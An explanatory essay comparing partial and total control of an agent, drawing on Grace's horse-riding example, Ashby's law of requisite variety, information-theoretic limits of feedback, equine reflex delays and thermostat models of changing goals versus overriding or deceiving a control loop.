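# Partial and total control of an agent: useful influence compared with domination

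## What it means to control a horse

Partial control and total control are two degrees of influence over an agent, a system that selects its own actions in pursuit of something. An agent can be an animal, a person, a robot or an AI model, and the controller is whoever or whatever tries to influence it. A controller with total control decides every detail of what the agent does, while one with partial control adjusts some aspects of the agent's behaviour and leaves the agent to work out the rest. Ordinary riding is partial control because the rider picks the road and the pace, while the horse looks after its own footing, balance and breathing. These are part of the horse's routine behaviour, meaning whatever it does competently without instruction. For most controllers and most agents, total control is probably not better than partial control, even though it appears to include everything partial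 control offers and more.

Katja Grace, who researches the future of artificial intelligence, asks in her short essay *Total horse takeover* (2019) what it would mean to take over a horse. The essay starts with talk of "taking over the world", a phrase she found hard to define, and turns to the horse as a smaller case. A king of the world might have taken it over, but so might someone who burned it, and it is unclear whether humans, the printing press or the idea of currency have already done so.

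### The ride to London

Grace argues that you would not want total control of a horse, in which you decide its every motion. If you had the horse's full strength and could magically send an order to each muscle, the horse would fall over, because you cannot keep half a ton of moving animal upright as the horse can. If you also ran its cells, it would die, and if you placed its atoms, the result would not be a horse at all, even a dead one. Grace attributes these failures to the controller's limited information and computing capacity. A reader of the essay recognised the problem from lucid dreams, where, once the dreamer is in charge, the other people say and do only what the dreamer makes up for them, which becomes tedious within about three seconds.

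Giving the horse only a goal also fails. If you told it to take you to London, it would have to reason backward from arrival to the steps that lead there, down to hopping over a log and drawing its next breath. It can't do this because it has no map and may not know what London is. The rider has to plan the route and break it into instructions the horse can use, such as turning left or going straight on.

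Riders also control some of the details, so the work is not divided neatly into large decisions for the rider and small ones for the horse. Riders correct the horse's motion from moment to moment to stay on. They steer around chickens to avoid frightening them, or keep to the side while another horse passes. At the same level of detail, they rely on the horse to avoid rocks and holes and to put some effort into keeping them aboard.

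Grace's proposal is that a desirable kind of control over a system has roughly these features:

1. The system behaves as it would anyway.
2. The controller can adjust aspects of the system, and the system supports the adjustment.
3. The adjustment forwards the controller's goals.

An adjustment is a change that the controller makes to one aspect of the agent's behaviour. Grace calls it "support" when the agent reworks its lower-level actions so that the adjustment succeeds. When you push the horse to the left, it finds new places for its feet. When you pull it to a halt, it changes its heart rate, its breathing and the tension in its legs.

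A change of gait requires many adjustments within the horse's body. When a horse goes from rest to a gallop, its oxygen consumption rises about forty-fold. According to *Equine Welfare during Exercise*, its heart rate rises from 30 beats a minute or fewer to a peak of 210–230, and its breathing rate from 10–15 breaths a minute to 110–130, with each breath more than twice as deep. The spleen contracts, and the share of red cells in the blood rises from about 40% to about 60%. *Equine exercise physiology* reports that breathing has no regular relation to gait at a walk or trot, but that at a canter or gallop horses normally breathe in close step with their stride, probably because the contents of the abdomen act like a piston and the limbs flex the back and chest. A rider who asks for a canter therefore also gets a new breathing pattern, without asking for it and generally without knowing.

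On this account, a controller's power is limited to changes for which the agent can and will fill in the details. Grace gives three examples of changes beyond that limit. You can make holes in a horse's legs, but the horse has no way of accommodating them, so it bleeds and gets into difficulties. If you want it to travel on a horse-sized bicycle, it probably can't oblige, even if its body would in principle permit it. And if you lift one of its feet high in the air, the horse responds with lower-level actions of its own, but it uses them to put the foot down again.

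She leaves open the large question of how the horse could know what an adjustment is for. It would need to know this to replace the oxygen a faster pace uses up without also stepping onto a treadmill to cancel the extra distance.

### Feedback loops and delegation

The lifted leg is the most instructive of the three cases because the horse resists the change even though it is undamaged and competent. A more exact idea of what control is helps explain why the horse resists here but goes along with a pull on the rein.

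In *Control* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, looks for what determines the direction in which a mind pushes the world. The essay considers several definitions but settles on none. Under one, an element controls another by making it do something; under another, by modifying its state. A commenter replied that these definitions are far too broad. Water freezing in a crack will split a rock, and an avalanche determines what happens to a village in its path, but neither controls anything. The avalanche would come down the same way if the village were not there, and it would not change course to hit the village if it were about to miss. Quarry workers who leave wet slabs of slate out in winter so that frost will split them into sheets do exercise control, because they do whatever is needed to bring the slate to the form they want.

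The avalanche lacks a feedback loop. In the commenter's account, such a loop needs a variable to control, a means of sensing it, a reference value at which to hold it, a range of actions that influence it, and a rule for choosing among those actions. The rule has to pick actions that tend to shrink the difference *r* − *s* between the reference value *r* and the sensed value *s*. For example, if a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the office has cooled to 17, the difference is 3 degrees. The thermostat turns the heating on, then turns it off when the difference has closed. If someone opens a window, the thermostat needs no information about the window, because it responds to a fall in temperature whatever the cause.

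A standing animal plausibly keeps its posture in much the same way as a standing person, one of the commenter's examples. Lifting a horse's leg disturbs something the horse is regulating, so the horse counteracts the disturbance. A rein instead changes where the horse is heading and leaves it to balance itself.

The commenter goes further and proposes that body and mind consist of many layers of such loops, with the output of higher loops setting the reference values for lower ones, down to the muscles and the body's chemistry. If that were right, support would have a simple mechanism. A change to a reference value near the top would pass down through the layers, and each lower loop would adjust to its new target without further instruction. The lowest layers are ordinary physiology. The commenter grants that the upper ones are speculative, and tsvibt was not persuaded that they explain much,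 because even if a mind is built of control loops, nobody can yet identify its reference values or say where they come from. The proposal seems safe enough for a horse's heart and lungs, but it is closer to a guess for the horse's readiness to leave the stable on a wet morning.

Two terms from the essay describe the rider's role. Criterial delegation is controlling something by setting a criterion that it will apply when it controls other things. For example, someone who turns a thermostat's dial sets the temperature at which the thermostat switches the boiler. Goal delegation is the special case in which the criterion is a goal, so the controller gets an outcome by having another agent pursue it. A general who orders a commander to take a bridge is delegating a goal. If the road is blocked, the commander can look for another road, or boats. A thermostat can't look for alternatives in this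 way, and tsvibt denies that simple feedback systems have goals at all, because a goal implies control of some breadth.

Telling a horse "take me to London" fails because it is goal delegation to an agent that cannot hold the goal. "Turn left" requires less of the horse and looks more like criterial delegation, in which the rider sets a heading and the horse applies it in choosing where to put its feet. These categories don't fit perfectly, since a horse does have some fairly broad goals (it will find its own way to food), and a rider can sometimes use them.

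The essay calls the usual form of such arrangements "cybernetic control", in which one element delegates criteria to another and is mostly superior to it. The delegator is only mostly superior because there would be no point in delegating if the delegate were not stronger in some narrow respect. tsvibt adds that the delegate will often need constant feedback and new settings from above. A rider's hands give a horse much the same thing. The essay distinguishes cybernetic control from domination, where one element acts to keep another inferior to it.

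### Control as reaching one's goals

So far this report has treated control as a relation between a controller and an agent. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start instead from what the controller wants. They observe that much of the writing on "losing control" to AI never defines control, and that older definitions are specific to particular fields. In the armed forces, control is a commander's authority over part of what subordinate organisations do. In engineering, it is the manipulation of an input so that an output behaves as desired. Their own definition is meant to cover all such cases. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not foregone conclusions and reliably achieve them, or "set and get goals" for short.

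The definition excludes the sunrise, which reliably happens as we would wish but would happen whatever we did. It also excludes winning the lottery by honest play, which is possible but not reliable. The definition separates the entity, which sets the goal, from the system it uses to achieve that goal, and it allows a system to contain other entities with their own goals. When someone rides a horse, the rider is the entity, and the system consists of the horse, the saddle, the reins and the rider's own hands and eyes. The horse is also a smaller entity within that system.

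On this account, an entity must be able to set and change goals to be in control. Its system needs a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention, enough capacity to handle the situations its environment presents, and parts whose goals are sufficiently aligned with the entity's own. Chin and colleagues define a function *f* of a goal *g* and a system *s*, where *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of *g* if it has available some system *s* for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. It can be in control of *g* without being in control of every sub-goal of *g*. For example, a rider can be in control of reaching London without being in control of where each hoof lands, even though the journey depends on the horse's steps.

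The main example is a delivery company. The company sets its drivers' routes and schedules and shapes their choices with rules and bonuses. It controls delivery even though it does not drive the trucks or unload the parcels. Similarly, a shepherd with a dog can control a flock without directly controlling any single sheep. On this view, "absolute control", or certainty of achieving any goal one sets, is impossible because loops fail, no system can counter every disturbance, and an entity that works through others gives them some power. The argument also draws on Ezio Di Nucci's idea that more control in one place can mean less in another. For example, a manager who restricts skilled staff too closely may lose the good solution they were there to find.

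This agrees with Grace about the ride to London, but the two definitions are not equivalent. A rider might doze while the horse walks home to its stable at dusk. If the rider could turn the horse at any moment, Grace's conditions seem to hold. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the rider is not in control of getting home, since the horse would get there anyway. The definitions also disagree about a butcher who wants horsemeat and has the tools to get it. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the butcher is in control of that goal, because he can set it and reliably achieve it. In Grace's sense he has no useful control of the horse, because nothing the horse does supports the change. Neither verdict seems mistaken to me. Chin and colleagues describe control of an outcome, which may involve an agent as one means among others, while Grace describes a relation to an agent that goes on working,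 so only Grace's definition distinguishes steering a horse from using it up.

On a more radical view, neither of them is describing control. Watson and Brezovec, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that social systems continually reproduce themselves by their own internal logic, so an outsider cannot instruct them, only perturb them and see what they do. A pull on the rein is also a perturbation, and its effect depends on the horse. Chin and colleagues reply that the dispute is largely about framing. Watson and Brezovec recommend observing how a system operates and shaping its conditions instead of issuing commands, and someone who does this well enough to bring about the results they want has imperfect but real control. If we refuse to call this control, we lose a way to distinguish riders who reach their destination from those who don't. This seems right, at least where the results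 are reliable.

### Whether the definition draws a line

A reviewer on LessWrong, a discussion forum where Grace's essay also appeared, liked the title and the idea but declined to endorse the essay for collection. The reviewer objected that the essay discusses different ways to control a horse at length, but its definition rules none of them out. Total control then means controlling everything you can control, which the reviewer considered true but uninteresting. The reviewer also thought Grace had not made clear what the controller may adjust, asking about the horse's steroid production, neurotransmitters and blood flow, and remarking that someone who fully controlled a horse's movements could surely make it put holes in its own thighs.

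The reviewer also thought that Grace's examples favour the simpler rule of treating the horse as a black box, letting it do what it is good at, and stepping in only where it falls short. On this view, each correction on the way to London makes up for something the horse can't do. The rule works well for the route but not for the chickens, because a horse is able to walk around chickens but has no reason to mind frightening them. A rule about competence covers adjustments that supply a skill the agent lacks, but not those that supply a preference of the controller's.

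Whether the charge of emptiness holds depends on what "can control" means. If it means whatever the controller can physically bring about, the charge is false. Anyone with a drill can put holes in a horse's legs, but Grace's definition excludes this because the horse does not rework its lower-level actions to make the holes succeed. If "can control" means "can adjust with the horse's support", the sentence is circular, but the definition is not therefore empty, because one can test for support by making the change and observing whether the horse's own activity carries it forward or reverses it. The lifted leg shows that a change can be trivial to make and still lack the horse's support, even when the horse is perfectly healthy.

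The demand for a clear line is harder to meet. Blood flow is the easiest of the reviewer's cases. A rider changes it every day by asking for a gallop but cannot set it separately, because a horse cannot raise its heart rate on request, so blood flow is part of the support and not an available adjustment. Steroids are a harder case. A horse given steroids will build muscle, which its heart and lungs will serve, but mammals given such hormones also tend to make less of their own, much as in the example of the lifted leg. The horse supports the change in one respect and opposes it in another. Driving a horse onto a spiked fence presents a similar difficulty, because its legs support the movement but the rest of its body cannot support the result. In such cases the answer depends on which change we count as the adjustment, and Grace gives no rule for choosing.

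Training creates a problem for the first clause of the definition, under which the system behaves "as it would". A farrier (the tradesman who fits horseshoes) holds up a horse's leg for minutes at a time, and a horse used to this shifts its weight and stands on the other three. So one of Grace's own limiting cases moves to the other side of the line once the horse has had some practice. That is compatible with her account, since she expects the range of possible adjustments to grow as the horse learns. But training also changes how the horse ordinarily behaves, and a drug that acted on its neurotransmitters might change this just as thoroughly in an afternoon. In each case, the altered horse is behaving as it now would. Grace does not specify whether the baseline is the horse before or after the intervention, and without that the reviewer's question about neurotransmitters has no answer.

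## Why directing every movement fails

Grace tentatively explains why the fully controlled horse falls over by arguing that extra levers help a controller only to the extent that it knows, and can calculate, which way to move each one. A spare lever does no harm if the controller can leave it alone. Total control removes that option because a muscle without an order goes slack, so the rider has to supply every order that used to come from the horse's nervous system. Whether a rider could do this depends on quantities that cybernetics (the study of regulation in animals and machines) and information theory offer ways to estimate.

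### A game against disturbances

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby presents regulation as a game played on a table of letters. Player D, the disturbance, picks one of three rows. Player R, the regulator, sees which row it is and picks one of three columns. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, and R wants an *a*.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
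|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

For a horse, the rows could be three ways of losing its footing, the columns could be three ways of shifting its weight, and *a* could be staying on its feet. R can always get *a* by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Every row contains all three outcomes, so R could also hold the outcome at *b* or *c*. A regulator that can cancel every disturbance can therefore also choose the outcome.

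If we take away column γ, R loses whenever D picks row 3. R can't stretch α or β to cover it, because no column contains the same letter twice. This is Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he summed up as "only variety can destroy variety". Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Variety, V, is the number of possibilities, measured here on a logarithmic scale. V(D) is the variety of the disturbances and V(R) that of the responses. K is the part of the disturbances' variety that passive buffering absorbs, and V(E) is the variety left in the things that matter, such as whether the horse is upright. With three disturbances, two responses and no buffering, V(E) must be at least log₂3 − log₂2 ≈ 0.58 bits. A single fixed outcome would have a variety of zero, so the two responses can't guarantee one.

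Grace's claim holds in this game. Extra responses help R only when it has the information to choose among them. Suppose D picks each row equally often. If R cannot see the row, it wins one round in three whichever column it picks, so having three columns is no better than having one. If R can tell only whether the row is 3, it can win two rounds in three.

R also needs very little computing capacity, because it is given the table. No such table exists for a horse. If each of four hooves can land on firm, soft or sloping ground, the table would need 3⁴ = 81 rows before allowing for speed or a shift in the rider's weight. Roger Conant and Ashby later argued for a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, with the corollary that a brain has to learn by forming models of its environment. A horse has had years to learn how its own body moves, and a rider who took over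 its muscles would have to learn this from the beginning.

Not everyone accepts requisite variety as a law. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it a "limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth can lead designers to miss good options. The biographical page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* calls it a very simple theorem with profound consequences. I think both descriptions are fair. The result follows from the assumption that no single response deals with two disturbances. If we add a column that reads *a*, *a*, *a*, that one response handles every disturbance. Lying down is such a response for a horse, since no stumble can then bring it down, but the horse can't carry a rider that way. Springy legs are more useful because they absorb a rut without any command, and in the formula they belong to K.

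According to Chin and colleagues, the controller's whole system must have requisite variety, and the rider's system includes the horse. The horse's many ways of catching itself therefore add to what the rider can cope with under partial control, but a rider who takes total control loses them and has to replace them. Chin and colleagues also include how often a system can intervene and whether it can react in time, which Grace's claim leaves out.

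### The information that feedback needs

Ashby's table counts responses. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, count information instead. They measure uncertainty about a system's state by its entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of state x. If a hoof is equally likely to be in any of eight positions, its entropy is 3 bits, and this falls to zero once only one position is possible. To keep a system where you want it, you have to be able to bring its entropy down. Their bound is

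ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

- ΔH(closed) is the entropy that the controller removes from the system using feedback.
- ΔH(open) is the most it could remove without feedback, acting without regard to the system's present state.
- I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C, meaning how much the controller's reading reduces the uncertainty about the system.

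So feedback can improve on the best blind action by at most one bit for each bit the controller gathers. The paper's example works like a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, which the controller can leave or flip. Without looking, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty, because flipping a switch in an unknown position leaves its position unknown. Looking yields 1 bit, and the controller can then set the switch to 0 for certain, which removes exactly 1 bit of entropy. A spring that forced the switch to 0 from either position would, like the column of *a*s, need no information, and ΔH(open) would account for the whole reduction.

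Touchette and Lloyd also show that a controller that can't observe the system does no better by mixing its actions than by sticking to the single best one. Such a controller needs only one setting of the levers, which is Grace's claim in an extreme form. According to *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008), only new information reduces the entropy when feedback is repeated, so looking again at a hoof that hasn't moved doesn't help. A dead horse's posture is also very predictable, so low entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient.

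An unstable system does not stay where it is put. In an unstable mode, a pattern of movement in which errors feed on themselves, any deviation grows in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is the growth rate and t is time. The range of states the system might be in therefore widens by a factor of e^λ each second. To shrink that range to its former width, the controller needs enough information to identify which of e^λ equal slices contains the system's state, and this takes λ·log₂(e) bits. Under the data-rate theorem, the controller needs more than this many bits each second to stabilise the mode. The threshold is about 1.44λ bits a second, or one bit each time the error doubles.

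The usual example is a pendulum standing on its end, such as a point mass on top of a light rod of length L = 1.5 metres. For a small lean θ, gravity accelerates the fall in proportion to the lean, so θ″ = (g/L)θ. The growing solution has a growth rate of λ = √(g/L) = √(9.81/1.5) ≈ 2.56 per second. The lean doubles about every 0.27 seconds, and the controller needs about 3.7 bits a second to keep the mass up.

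Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti (2019), in *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels*, tried this on a real pendulum, an 18-centimetre plywood sheet that two propellers held upright. Short pendulums fall faster, and theirs had a growth rate of 7.32 per second, for which the theorem requires 10.56 bits a second. With delays of up to 6 milliseconds, they kept it upright with messages that contained only 8.66 bits a second. This is consistent with the theorem because the sensor sent a message only when the error reached a threshold, so the timing of each message also carried information. With delays of up to 15 milliseconds, the messages had to grow from 1 bit to 7, because a late message describes a state that the pendulum has already left.

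A human can easily control a single mode that needs 3.7 bits a second. People balance broomsticks on their palms and stay upright all day while thinking about something else. A horse is no harder to control if we treat it as one pendulum. *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits* (Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues, 2026) models a mammal recovering from a push as a point mass at the height of its legs. For a 500-kilogram animal, the paper's scaling rule gives a pendulum about 1.6 metres tall, which needs slightly less than 3.7 bits a second.

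The single-pendulum model leaves out what makes a horse hard to control. A body on four jointed legs can buckle in many ways, and *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* establishes that each unstable mode needs its own reliable stream of information. Uneven ground keeps adding disturbances that the controller cannot predict from the last step. If the controller is unsure of the system's constants, such as the stiffness of a tendon, the required data rate also depends on that uncertainty, as *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) shows. The simple formula also applies only to small leans. For nonlinear systems, *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) treats staying near a point and recovering from anywhere as fundamentally different problems.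 Controlling a horse that is already falling is the second, harder problem.

All these figures are also minimums that assume perfectly efficient messages. Someone who commands muscles one by one has to send much more. Suppose, for illustration, that a horse had 100 relevant muscles and the rider set each to one of eight tensions ten times a second. The rider would send 100 × 3 × 10 = 3,000 bits a second, about 800 times the rate needed to control the pendulum. Many of those bits would be redundant, since muscles work in groups, but the rider would have to know the groups to leave those bits out. A rider who only chooses between left, right and straight on at a crossroads supplies at most 1.6 bits and can then attend to other things.

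### Reaction time and the galloping hoof

Even a rider with enough information might get it too late. In *Scaling of sensorimotor delays in terrestrial mammals*, More and Donelan (2018) estimated the delay in the fastest reflex of mammals from shrews to elephants. They added up the time it takes to sense a stretch, carry the signal to the spinal cord and back, pass it to the muscle, and build up force. The total is about 31·M^0.21 milliseconds, where M is the animal's mass in kilograms. For a 500-kilogram animal, this is about 114 milliseconds, including about 34 for nerve conduction and about 77 for the muscle itself. Their scaling rules also give the time a foot spends on the ground. The horse figures below are calculated from these rules, not measured on horses, and the rule for total delay could be off by about 30% either way.

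| Interval | Approximate duration |
|---|---|
| Hoof on the ground, 500 kg animal at top sprint | 106 ms |
| Fastest reflex, 500 kg animal | 114 ms |
| Delay in human standing balance | 100–160 ms |
| Deliberate human response to something seen | 200 ms or more |
| Whole stride, 500 kg animal at top sprint | 560 ms |

The range for human balance comes from Mohamed Thangal and colleagues, and the figure for deliberate responses is a common rule of thumb. A rider who saw a hoof land badly would still be reacting when the hoof left the ground. The horse's muscle would then need perhaps another 77 milliseconds to reach full force, and by then about half the stride would be over.

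But the horse's own reflex is too slow as well. More and Donelan point out that even in an animal of about 200 kilograms, the reflex delay is nearly as long as the foot stays on the ground in a sprint. If the animal steps into a hole, it can't recover with the same leg. It has to rely on the mechanics of its body or recover with its other legs when they land.

Mohamed Thangal and colleagues simulated how much a delay slows movement. Their feedback controller pushes in proportion to the error it senses, but that error is out of date, so if it pushes hard, it keeps pushing after the leg has reached its target and the leg overshoots. It therefore has to use only a fraction of the muscles' strength, and in their simplest model the fastest response without overshoot takes about seven times the delay. By their scaling rules, a 500-kilogram animal that trips at a sprint needs about 0.73 seconds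 to reposition a foreleg, which is longer than the leg's whole swing of about 0.43 seconds. A movement planned in advance and carried out at full force takes about 0.28 seconds. With a human delay of 0.2 seconds, the sevenfold rule would give about 1.4 seconds.

These estimates come from simulations that treat limbs as simple pendulums, and the researchers say they need experimental tests. They cite one experiment consistent with the simulations, in which lengthening the delay in a stick insect's leg reflexes produced tremors. If the models are roughly right, the horse stays up largely because it doesn't depend on plain feedback. Its legs resist a disturbance before any nerve has responded, its spinal circuits maintain the rhythm of its gait, and it can prepare movements in advance. Total control removes the prepared movements and probably some of the legs' mechanical resistance, because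 how a leg gives under a sudden load depends partly on how tense its muscles already are.

To make up for the delay, a rider would have to predict what the horse's body was about to do. People can learn to do this for their own bodies. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues describe experiments in which Rasman and colleagues used a robotic balance simulator to delay the sensory feedback people use to stand. With training, participants learned to compensate for as much as 400 milliseconds of extra delay. But standing is a slow task, and accurate prediction requires an accurate model of the body. Large animals' limbs have little damping, so even small errors in the model make the limbs overshoot and oscillate. A practised rider probably has a good enough model of a horse to stay in the saddle, but knowing when to tighten each muscle in its shoulder would require a much better one.

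### A far better informed controller

Total control is still possible under these results, because the limits depend on what the controller knows and how quickly it can act. Ashby's player wins every round if it can see the row and has enough responses. Touchette and Lloyd's controller removes all uncertainty about the switch once it knows the switch's position. An ordinary digital connection can easily carry the 3,000 bits a second in the muscle example.

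A controller with sensors in every joint, an accurate model of the horse and the ground ahead, and a fast computer could send the muscles the same signals that the horse's nervous system would have sent. It would then do about as well as the horse, and better when it detected a hole that the horse had missed. It might also avoid most of the 34 milliseconds of nerve conduction. It could not avoid the muscles' own delay or the time it takes to swing a heavy leg. *Scaling of inertial delays in terrestrial mammals* finds that this swing time grows faster with body size than the delay in nerves and muscles. But the muscle delay and the swing time limit the horse equally, so they are no reason to leave the horse in control of its muscles.

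Such a controller would need current information as well as extensive background knowledge. If it knew everything about equine anatomy but received information about each hoof a second late, the horse would probably still fall on rough ground that the controller hadn't surveyed. The controller would also be doing work that the horse does unasked, though this might not matter if it had plenty of capacity. Grace's warning is about controllers that are far from omniscient, and for them it seems correct. The limit it describes is practical and weakens as information, speed and computing capacity grow. A controller would probably overcome it for a horse standing in a field well before it could do so for one galloping over broken ground.

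## Changing a system's goal compared with overriding its actions

A controller that could run a horse's muscles well could also influence the horse in other ways. It could change the horse's goal and let it control its own muscles, push the horse from outside, or give it false information about where it is. These effects are hard to measure on an animal but easy to calculate for a heater, which has a single feedback loop.

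### Four ways to interfere with a heater

Suppose that a room would stay at 0°C without heating. A thermostat measures the room's temperature, *p*, and compares it with the reference value, *r*, which is the temperature on the dial. Most household thermostats only switch the heating on and off, but this one heats in proportion to the shortfall:

o = k(r − p)

Here *o* is the output, measured in the degrees of warmth that the heater adds, and *k* is the gain, the number of degrees of heating for each degree of error. Draughts, sunshine and anything else that changes the temperature make up the disturbance, *d*:

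p = o + d

Putting the first equation into the second and solving for *p* gives

p = (kr + d)/(1 + k)

With k = 50, r = 20 and d = 0, the room settles at 1000/51, or about 19.6°C. It stays slightly below 20 because this heater produces heat only when there is an error. The formula describes only the settled temperature, so it ignores delays, and it assumes the heater never reaches its maximum output.

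Each degree on the dial changes the room's temperature by 50/51 of a degree, while each degree of disturbance changes it by only 1/51. The table gives the settled temperature and heating after each of four interventions, and the temperature if a new draught then takes away 5 degrees of warmth.

| Intervention | Temperature | Heating | Temperature after a new draught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 19.6 | 19.5 |
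| Turn the dial up to 22 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 21.5 |
| Cool the room from outside by 5 | 19.5 | 24.5 | 19.4 |
| Fix the heating at 21.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 16.6 |
| Make the sensor read 2 too low | 21.6 | 21.6 | 21.5 |

Someone who turns the dial up to 22 gets a room about 2 degrees warmer without having to know how much heat this takes. The thermostat holds the new temperature as steadily as it held the old one, so the draught lowers it by only a tenth of a degree.

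An override replaces the system's own output with the controller's. If someone disconnects the thermostat and fixes the heating at 21.6, the room is just as warm, but the draught then cools it by the full 5 degrees because the temperature no longer affects the heating. To keep the room warm, the controller would have to notice the draught and turn up the heating, as the thermostat did before. A rider who takes over a horse's muscles would likewise have to notice disturbances and adjust every muscle at once.

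Outside heating or cooling has very little effect on the room's temperature. Applying 5 degrees of cooling lowers the temperature by only 0.1 degrees, because the heater makes up the other 4.9. If the thermostat could cool as well as heat, raising the temperature by 2 degrees would take 100 degrees of outside heating, 98 of which the thermostat would cancel. tsvibt describes a similar conflict, in which someone turns a thermostat up to 90°F and also switches on a window air conditioner. The room gets hot anyway, but a more powerful air conditioner forces the furnace to work harder.

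A strong enough push will eventually overpower the loop. If the heater could supply no more than 22 degrees, the same 5 degrees of cooling would bring the room down to 17. Any further cooling would then take full effect, so someone who overpowers a loop also removes its protection against further disturbances.

The fourth intervention is deception, which gives the loop a false input. Someone might hold an ice pack near the sensor so that it reads p − 2. The heating is then k(r − (p − 2)), which equals k((r + 2) − p), as if the dial were at 22. The room is just as warm, the heater's output is the same, and the draught again lowers the temperature by a tenth of a degree. However, the sensor reads 19.6 when the room is at 21.6. To tell this apart from a change of goal, you would have to check the dial or use a second thermometer.

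A false temperature reading matters if anything else depends on it. For example, if the sensor reads two degrees low, a safety switch meant to cut off the heating at 30 degrees would let the room reach 32. Whoever cools the sensor also has to keep it cold, whereas a dial stays where someone leaves it.

### Loops that set the goals of other loops

*Beyond reward prediction errors* contrasts engineered control systems, which get their reference values from a user, with living organisms, whose reference values come from within. An outsider therefore cannot set an animal's reference values directly. If the commenter on tsvibt's essay is right about layers, those values would come from higher control loops. This idea is part of control engineer William Powers's perceptual control theory, in which an organism acts to keep its perceptions at their reference values.

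*The Take Control Course* illustrates the layers with someone who wants to be successful. This goal could set a lower goal of meeting deadlines, which could set the goal of staying late to finish a project, and so on down to the movements of the body. *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm* gives the example of an arm, where loops in the spinal cord control muscle length and tendon tension. Loops higher in the nervous system would set the reference values for these spinal loops and would control slower, more abstract variables such as the arm's configuration.

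Powers thought that psychologists had misread behaviour because they overlooked such loops. Solving the heater's equations for the output instead of the temperature shows how this could happen:

o = k(r − d)/(1 + k) ≈ r − d

An observer who recorded only draughts and heating would find that each degree of cooling brought nearly one degree of extra heat. The thermostat would appear to respond to draughts, although it cannot detect them. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* quotes Powers's view that the simple chain from cause to effect, with the organism in the middle, is an illusion that control theory can explain. An article in The Psychologist applies the same reasoning to a sugary meal, treating the meal as a disturbance to blood glucose rather than a stimulus that produces a response.

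Terminology made the problem worse. Powers (1993) explains in *The Dispute Over Control Theory* that the "input" in an engineer's diagram is the reference value that the user sets, but behavioural scientists naturally took it to be sensory input. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) blamed four "blunders", including this one, for delaying a revolution in psychology. Another was to dismiss control theory as a mere analogy with machines.

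If Powers is right about stacked loops, an outsider who changes a goal may still meet resistance. Suppose that the room has an occupant, who turns the dial up by K = 10 degrees for each degree by which the room falls short of the temperature they want, R. If a visitor adds *e* degrees to whatever the occupant sets, the room settles at

p = (kKR + ke + d)/(1 + k + kK)

With R = 21.6, the dial settles at 20 and the room at 19.6, as before. If the visitor now turns the dial up 2 degrees, the occupant reverses most of the change and the room warms by less than 0.2 degrees. Persuading the occupant to want a room 2 degrees warmer raises the room temperature by about 1.8 degrees. A change of goal therefore lasts only if no higher loop reverses it. The occupant is the higher loop here, and corrects the visitor's change to the dial like any other disturbance.

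Deceiving the thermostat can also defeat the occupant's control, depending on how the occupant judges the temperature. If they go by how warm they feel, they turn the dial down and cancel most of the ice pack's effect, even if they never discover it. If they rely on the thermostat's display, both loops use the same false reading and the room warms by the full 2 degrees. Independent senses at the higher level therefore protect against false readings at the lower one. *AppraisalCloudPCT*, which applies the theory to robots, claims that controlling others can cause conflict, and that conflict between high-level loops can cause dysfunction.

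The theory has proved hard to make precise. Powers built simulations of stacked loops for an arm, but the robot-arm study describes them as demonstrations of principle and says there are no rigorous rules for constructing such a hierarchy. The commenter who defended the theory against tsvibt conceded that nobody had even a conjecture about how the whole hierarchy would form as an organism develops. tsvibt also asked where the "language" for stating a reference value would come from. This is a serious question when the value is something like "being successful" rather than a temperature.

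Evidence that the brain organises action in levels gives the theory only limited support. *The Take Control Course* cites reviews of brain imaging and modelling that favour some kind of hierarchy, including one that concluded that the higher elements are more stable and interact with the lower ones. But many theories predict a hierarchy. The distinctive claim of Powers's theory is that each level's output is the reference value for the level below. Finding levels in the brain doesn't test that claim.

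The theory also risks explaining too much. A runner who meets a target often sets a harder one, which creates an error instead of removing it. A defender can answer that a higher loop raised the target, but this answer would fit almost any behaviour unless someone can identify that loop independently. The result about the visitor and the occupant doesn't depend on settling this, since it needs only two loops, one of which adjusts the other.

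### How much a controller has to know

Someone who sets a heater's output directly has to know how much heat the room loses, while someone who uses the thermostat dial only has to know which way to turn it. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), by the Tufts University biologist Michael Levin, extends this comparison to systems in general. It arranges them along an "axis of persuadability" according to the most efficient way of changing what they do.

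A mechanical clock is at one end of the range because you can change it only by altering its parts, which requires knowing a lot about how it works. Simple feedback circuits, such as a thermostat, come next. You need to know how to read and rewrite the reference value, but not how the circuit will reach it. Animals that learn from rewards and punishments are further along, and you can train them without knowing how experience changes their goals. Human beings are at the far end because a rational argument can change a person's plans and values with almost no energy.

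Levin holds that only experiment can show where a system belongs on the scale from clock to human. The test is how much prediction and control an approach gives for the effort and knowledge it requires. Someone who places a thermostat too close to the human end may attribute hopes to it and be no better able to control it. Placing a system too close to the clock end leads to "intractable micromanagement", as when a rider tries to control a horse muscle by muscle.

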